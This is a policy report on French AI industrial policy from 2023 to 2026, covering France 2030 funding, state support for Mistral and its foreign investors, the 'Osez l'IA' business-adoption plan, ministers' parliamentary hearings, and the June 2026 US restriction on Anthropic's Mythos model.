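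In the 2026 budget bill, the government planned to award 30% less new France 2030 aid than in the previous year, according to a Sénat report. It still expected to pay out €293 million more, because payments on older projects were falling due, so the cut affected new applicants more than projects that already had an award. The government also asked for €450 million to raise the plan's total to €54.5 billion. Valentin says Lecornu's €655 million comes from France 2030, so either AI was gaining at the expense of the plan's other priorities, or some of the money was not new.

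### What the state gave Mistral

Bpifrance has held shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round in June 2023, alongside much larger private investors. The state also supports Mistral through ARGIMI, a France 2030 project in which Mistral works with two other companies, the national library and the national audiovisual archive. The partners are developing language models that use more copyright-free French cultural material. Mistral's share of the grant was probably small next to its other funds. By February 2025 the company had raised €1.2 billion, more than 100 times what the call for digital commons that funded ARGIMI had paid to all its recipients by June 2025.

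Mistral also had help from publicly funded computing outside France. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU helped to fund, and the American cloud company CoreWeave.

Public contracts may matter more in the long run. They give a young company income and a reference for other customers, and the Cour considered them more efficient than direct aid. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. At an Assemblée nationale inquiry hearing later that year, Mistral said its clients included public institutions. It had 1,000 employees and aimed to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year.

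Mistral had early support from senior politicians. Le Maire named it among his reasons for optimism in his February 2024 speech, when the company was less than a year old. A year later Bayrou wrote that Mistral proved it was possible to do more with less. This support, the coordinator's early meetings and Macron's dinner invitation gave Mistral political access that few start-ups have. That access is hard to value, but it was probably worth more to the company than the grants.

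### Is Mistral a sovereign company?

Eleven days after Le Maire's speech, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral would sell its new model, Mistral Large, its most capable yet, through Microsoft's cloud as well as its own service, and Microsoft would invest €15 million. Unlike Mistral's earlier free models, this one was not available to download. The news embarrassed people who had defended Mistral in the AI Act dispute as Europe's open alternative to the Americans.

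Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's own party, asked the government what it thought of Mistral's deal with Microsoft and its "renunciation" of open source. Marina Ferrari, Le Maire's junior minister for digital affairs, replied that the deal was good news for France and Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024). She said that Mistral had always combined open and commercial models, and that France should be glad such a young company could reach this agreement. She added that Mistral wanted many sales channels, which would reduce the risk of a few companies dominating the market.

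Ferrari had a point about sales, since a European model that nobody buys does little for European independence. Microsoft's €15 million investment also gave it no control over Mistral. Her argument about concentration is weaker, because every customer who uses Mistral through Microsoft's cloud also pays Microsoft. She did not say what would happen if Microsoft changed its terms. The government was not trying to keep Microsoft out, either. Microsoft promised to invest €4 billion in France, its largest investment in the country to date, at the May 2024 Choose France summit, the state's annual event for foreign investors.

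In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion and made ASML its largest shareholder, with about 11%. Valentin wrote the following summer that Mistral's main investors were not European, which is true of many earlier investors, including American venture funds and Nvidia, but not of ASML. The Dutch investment was a clear improvement for those who want Europe to be independent, but not for those who want Mistral in French hands, and officials often switch between these two aims without saying so. Because an 11% stake is well short of control, the economy minister's power to block foreign takeovers offered no obvious way to intervene.

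In 2026 a deputy at the Assemblée nationale asked Lescure which sovereign solutions France could count on the next time a foreign power cut off its access to AI. Mistral is an obvious candidate, because it trains its own models and customers can run the open ones on their own machines. But even with ASML's investment, it needs Nvidia's chips to train the next generation, and that dependence perhaps matters more than who owns the company. In an emergency France could keep using the models it had, but a long embargo on chips would gradually make them outdated.

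The state has been slow to follow its own advice. In 2020 the government promised to move the Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical data, from an American company's cloud to a European one within two years. It missed that deadline. In July 2025 it announced a tender for sovereign hosting of a copy of the main health database, due to begin in summer 2026. Lecornu's government also describes the planned chatbot for public employees as "sovereign". In July 2026 Valentin asked whose servers it would run on and whether they would have SecNumCloud certification, the French state's security label for cloud services.

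## Armand, Lombard and Lescure on AI since September 2024

Le Maire's three successors inherited the AI Act, an investment plan with much of its money already promised, and a large budget deficit that took up most of their time. They have argued less than he did about whether to regulate AI, and more about how to get French companies to use it and how to depend less on American AI.

### Antoine Armand

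Armand had no formal responsibility for AI, because Chappaz worked under another minister. His main task was the 2025 budget, and the government fell in early December. He may well have praised AI in one or two speeches that autumn, but he didn't have time to make policy on it.

In December 2024 the Treasury, Bercy's economic policy directorate, published a paper on the AI value chain, the sequence of businesses from chips to finished applications. The paper is evidence of what the ministry's economists thought, but they publish such papers under every minister, and there is no reason to read it as a statement of Armand's views.

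### Éric Lombard and "Osez l'IA"

Lombard had the digital portfolio back, with Chappaz as his minister delegate, but he too had other worries. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Eric Lombard* (2025), the record of a committee hearing on 30 April, deputies mostly asked him about American tariffs, failing factories and the deficit. He brought up AI when a deputy from the Rassemblement national blamed the government for the country's decline. Lombard answered that France was attractive to investors again, and cited the €109 billion from the Paris AI summit that February, which he correctly called "promises of investment".

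The hearing also covered STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker in which Bpifrance and Italian investors hold large stakes, and which had just announced about 1,000 job cuts in France. Lombard called the company a jewel of an industry of the future. He explained that it specialised in chips for products such as cars and household appliances, and that carmakers had built up large stocks. Companies train large AI models on other kinds of chips, so even a healthy STMicroelectronics would do little to reduce French dependence on Nvidia.

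The main AI measure of Lombard's term was "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), a plan of 1 July 2025 to spread AI through French business. Lombard and Bayrou, the prime minister, both wrote forewords to the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025) and credited Chappaz with the plan. It addressed the main weakness that the Cour des comptes criticised four months later.

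The government wanted all large companies to have adopted AI by 2030, up from 53%, along with 80% of small and mid-sized firms, up from 13%, and 50% of very small firms, up from 8%. Reaching the 80% target would require about 12% of all small and mid-sized firms to adopt AI each year.

How hard the targets are to meet depends on what counts as adopting AI, which the government did not define. Lombard wrote in his foreword that two in three employees were reportedly already using generative AI every day, often informally. France may have been close to the targets at launch if a firm counts as soon as someone there drafts emails with a chatbot, but 80% in five and a half years looks very ambitious if a firm has to redesign its invoicing or logistics around AI.

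The plan came with a €200 million support package. These were the main forms of help for individual companies:

| Measure | For whom | What the state offers |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis | Small and mid-sized firms with at least €1 million in turnover | 40% of the cost of ten days with an expert |
| Guaranteed loans | Firms with large AI projects | A state guarantee, through Bpifrance, on loans of up to several hundred thousand euros |
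| Acceleration programme | 100 firms with high potential | 18 months of support and half of up to €60,000 in development costs |
| Inria partnerships | Small and mid-sized firms, ten new partnerships a year | Help from Inria researchers |
| Pionniers de l'IA | Companies working on technological breakthroughs | €100,000 to €10 million over up to three years |

For everyone else, the government planned publicity and training. Its network of 300 "AI ambassadors" would include the heads of Orange and the state railway, and an influencer. It also planned monthly meetings between AI suppliers and possible customers. An online "AI academy" would help train 15 million people by 2030.

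The €200 million is far more than the €10 million that the strategy's second phase set aside to help companies adopt AI. It is less clear how much of the €200 million was new, because the third phase already had €100 million for Pionniers de l'IA. The more direct help was also small in scale. The state's share of development costs in the acceleration programme is at most €3 million, and Bpifrance expected to co-finance diagnoses for "several thousand" firms. Very small businesses, which had the furthest to go in relative terms, mostly had only the ambassadors and the academy.

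### Lombard's argument

In his foreword, Lombard called AI a "technological shock" but saw it as an opportunity rather than a threat. He said it could write a tradesman's price quote, speed up a market study or support a medical diagnosis. He wrote that it would change jobs and create new ones, without mentioning any it might destroy. Elsewhere in the plan, the labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, went further, writing that the real risk for jobs was that France would miss out on AI.

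Lombard also made a sovereignty argument, writing that AI would shape so much of the economy that France could not delegate control of it. For that reason, he wrote, the country was investing in its talent, infrastructure and "champions" such as Mistral.

These two arguments are harder to combine than the foreword suggests. A plumber who wants help with quotes will probably choose the cheapest tool or the one that comes with the office software, which is often American. Lombard saw the problem, since he asked in a separate statement in the plan for France to develop its own AI and spread its use at the same time. Chappaz hoped that the meetings with suppliers would lead companies to French and European products. But the published conditions for the diagnoses and the loans do not require a European supplier. The plan could therefore meet all its targets while making French companies more dependent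 on American models.

There is little good evidence of results so far. Messéant (2026), in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*, an opinion piece for the site Contrepoints, reported that Le Hénanff, Chappaz's successor, had asked Mistral's chatbot what her team had achieved for France. The answer included 600 AI ambassadors in 20 regions and 35,000 companies reached. These figures come from a chatbot, not official statistics, and France has only 18 regions. Even if the company figure is right, it counts companies that have heard about AI, while the targets are for companies that use it.

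### Roland Lescure's first hearings

Lescure presented his programme to both houses of parliament in November 2025, a month after taking office. AI was a small part of it, but he told senators on 5 November that digital technology and AI were pillars of his ministry, essential to competitiveness and productivity "while maintaining our social model", according to the record in Loisier, Noël and Redon-Sarrazy (2025), *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des affaires économiques*. Two weeks later he told deputies that an ageing population was holding back productivity and straining the welfare system. He seems to have seen AI partly as a way to pay for pensions and health care.

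At the second hearing, on 19 November, Lescure compared the coming industrial strategy to the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, the forerunner of the EU. The new strategy would rest on low-carbon energy and AI, "and still a bit of steel" (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Roland Lescure*, 2025). He then moved on to energy planning without explaining the AI part of the comparison.

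Lescure was more specific about public purchasing. He had returned the day before from a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, where, he said, technology entrepreneurs had told ministers that they needed simple rules and public contracts, not subsidies. He wanted a preference for European products to become a condition of public aid and a criterion in public contracts, which are worth about €2 trillion a year across Europe. The Cour des comptes had just recommended something similar for French AI. Lescure admitted that governments still had to agree on what counted as a European product, in both digital technology and cars. That will be awkward for AI, since a model that a Paris company trains on American chips in an American cloud could be classed as European or not.

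Lescure was also careful not to provoke Washington. After deputies voted to double the French tax on large digital companies, he warned them that the United States might retaliate against wine and spirits exporters. He preferred an international agreement on taxing multinationals.

Lescure also faced a practical case of digital sovereignty at the hearings. EDF, the state electricity company, planned to sell 64% of Exaion, a subsidiary that works with supercomputers, to the American company Mara for €168 million. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori of the Rassemblement national asked Lescure to oppose the sale and to define "strategic". Lescure did not define the term, but said later in the hearing that Exaion had only 0.1% of France's supercomputing capacity, that EDF would remain a shareholder, and that his ministry would review the deal as it does about 450 other foreign investments each year.

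The 0.1% figure is a good reason not to treat Exaion as a national emergency. His other defence, made earlier to senators, was that this was an investor taking a stake and not a sale. That was weaker, because a 64% stake normally gives the buyer control.

### The G7 finance track

France chaired the G7, the group of large advanced economies, in 2026, and the work on AI was divided as it was at Bercy. According to the Présidence française du G7 (2026), Lescure and the governor of the Banque de France led the finance track, and Le Hénanff led the digital track.

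AI appeared once among the finance track's aims, under fair competition, where France wanted to open discussions about competition in the AI sector. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Le Maire had complained about Nvidia's dominance, so this was a familiar French concern in more diplomatic language. France probably could not hope for more than discussions in a group that includes the United States, where most of the dominant companies are based. Under financial stability, the track also aimed to anticipate the effects of new technologies, but this aim did not mention AI by name.

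Le Hénanff was responsible for AI safety. France wanted the digital ministers to work towards an international consensus on it, at a time when awareness of risks such as malicious use and cyberattacks "seems to be fading". It also wanted a common definition of open-source AI and better ways to compare tools that detect AI-generated content. These were plans from February, before the ministers met in May, and are not evidence of what the G7 agreed.

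### The American restriction of June 2026

On Saturday 13 June 2026, two days before the G7 leaders were due to meet at Évian, the US government announced a restriction on foreigners' access to AI from the American company Anthropic. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, Xavier Albertini, a centre-right deputy, said that Washington had forced Anthropic to reserve its most advanced models for Americans, and that tools used all over Europe had stopped working overnight. In his reply, Lescure mentioned only one model, Mythos, which he said was now restricted to American citizens.

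The difference matters because most French companies could manage without one top model much more easily than without the tools they use every day. Both men spoke in a political debate three days after the announcement, and neither is a reliable source for the order's exact terms.

Albertini said that Washington cited cybersecurity but really wanted to dominate. Lescure thought the decision might backfire, because companies everywhere, including American ones, would learn to do without Mythos, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could no longer use it. He expected the Americans to reassess and adjust the decision within days.

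Albertini asked what France could fall back on the next time this happened. Lescure pointed to the money that Lecornu had announced that morning, and said that the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. He did not mention Mistral. Replacing Palantir was a concrete decision about a sensitive service, but it was Lecornu's, and it did not answer Albertini's question. Palantir is best known for software that analyses large amounts of data, and replacing it does not provide a substitute for Mythos.

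He did offer some encouragement. He said that Americans, when asked which competitors they fear most in AI, name China first, other Americans second and Europe third.

### The "third way"

Lescure also said that Europe could find a third way between no regulation, which he called the Far West, and "disorderly and ill-considered" regulation. He described this as intelligent regulation that would protect the most vulnerable and let a sovereign AI industry develop.

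Lescure aimed the second extreme at Washington, though from Le Maire it might have been a criticism of Brussels. Answering another deputy that day, Lescure said that the last few days had shown how to do things badly, with regulation going from the Far West to complete nonsense. In his account, both extremes were American and Europe was the sensible alternative. This is a clear change of tone from "innovate before regulating", but recent events in the United States had made European regulation easier to praise.

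The other deputy, Erwan Balanant, had asked how AI could respect rights and democracy. He addressed his question to "Madame la ministre", apparently expecting Le Hénanff, and when Lescure corrected him, he joked that AI had written it. Lescure replied that France had to invent its own model and protect children in particular. Cyrielle Chatelain, who had questioned Cédric O about Mistral a month earlier, then called out to ask what Lescure was doing in concrete terms, according to the Assemblée nationale.

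Lescure answered that France had been a pioneer in banning social media for young people, and that AI posed the same threats to children many times over. He added that foreign interference in elections was a danger to everyone. Chatelain then asked whether Lescure had got his concrete solutions from ChatGPT. Lescure went on to call for investment in AI companies, data centres and electricity, so that France would have sovereign solutions produced entirely in France and Europe. Balanant also interjected that Lescure had forgotten copyright, but Lescure did not address this.

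Chatelain was right about regulation. Lescure named no AI rule that he wanted to add, change or keep, and a ban on social media is not an AI rule. Her objection is less fair on investment, where the government had at least promised money. But a production chain entirely in France and Europe is a distant goal, given the dependence on Nvidia, and Lescure gave no date for it.

He had told Albertini to expect announcements at that week's VivaTech fair. On 19 June, Clubic's *13 milliards d'euros pour la tech française et européenne* (2026) reported that the economy minister was starting a new phase of the Tibi initiative, which encourages insurers and other large investors to put money into technology funds. The €13 billion was private money for French and European technology in general, so it is not yet clear how much will reach AI companies. Even so, the new phase responded more directly than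 any of his statements in parliament to the shortage of capital that Le Maire used to complain about.

### The AI Act and the omnibus

Lescure did not mention the AI Act, Europe's existing law on AI, in either answer, so it was unclear whether he saw it as the intelligent regulation he had in mind or as something to correct. This mattered in practice because the European Commission had proposed an "AI omnibus" in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the Act, and governments were negotiating over it in 2026. A minister who believed in the third way could have supported the delay to spare European developers or opposed it to protect the public.

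His earlier remarks do not settle the question. The Commission published the omnibus on 19 November 2025, the day of his hearing at the Assemblée. His comments on European digital law that afternoon were about extending the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms, to the largest cloud companies, and enforcing the Digital Services Act, which deals with harmful content. Not all of the AI Act was postponed. Several of its main measures took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the ministère de l'Économie's *Règlement européen sur l'IA*, which presents them as ways to inform and protect internet users.

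At the same hearing, Lescure praised Le Hénanff's "enormous work" on digital sovereignty, including her work in Brussels on the cloud. Le Hénanff answered the questions at the Sénat's hearing on the government's AI strategy on 4 November 2026, as Molierac (2026) reported in *Souveraineté et emplois*.
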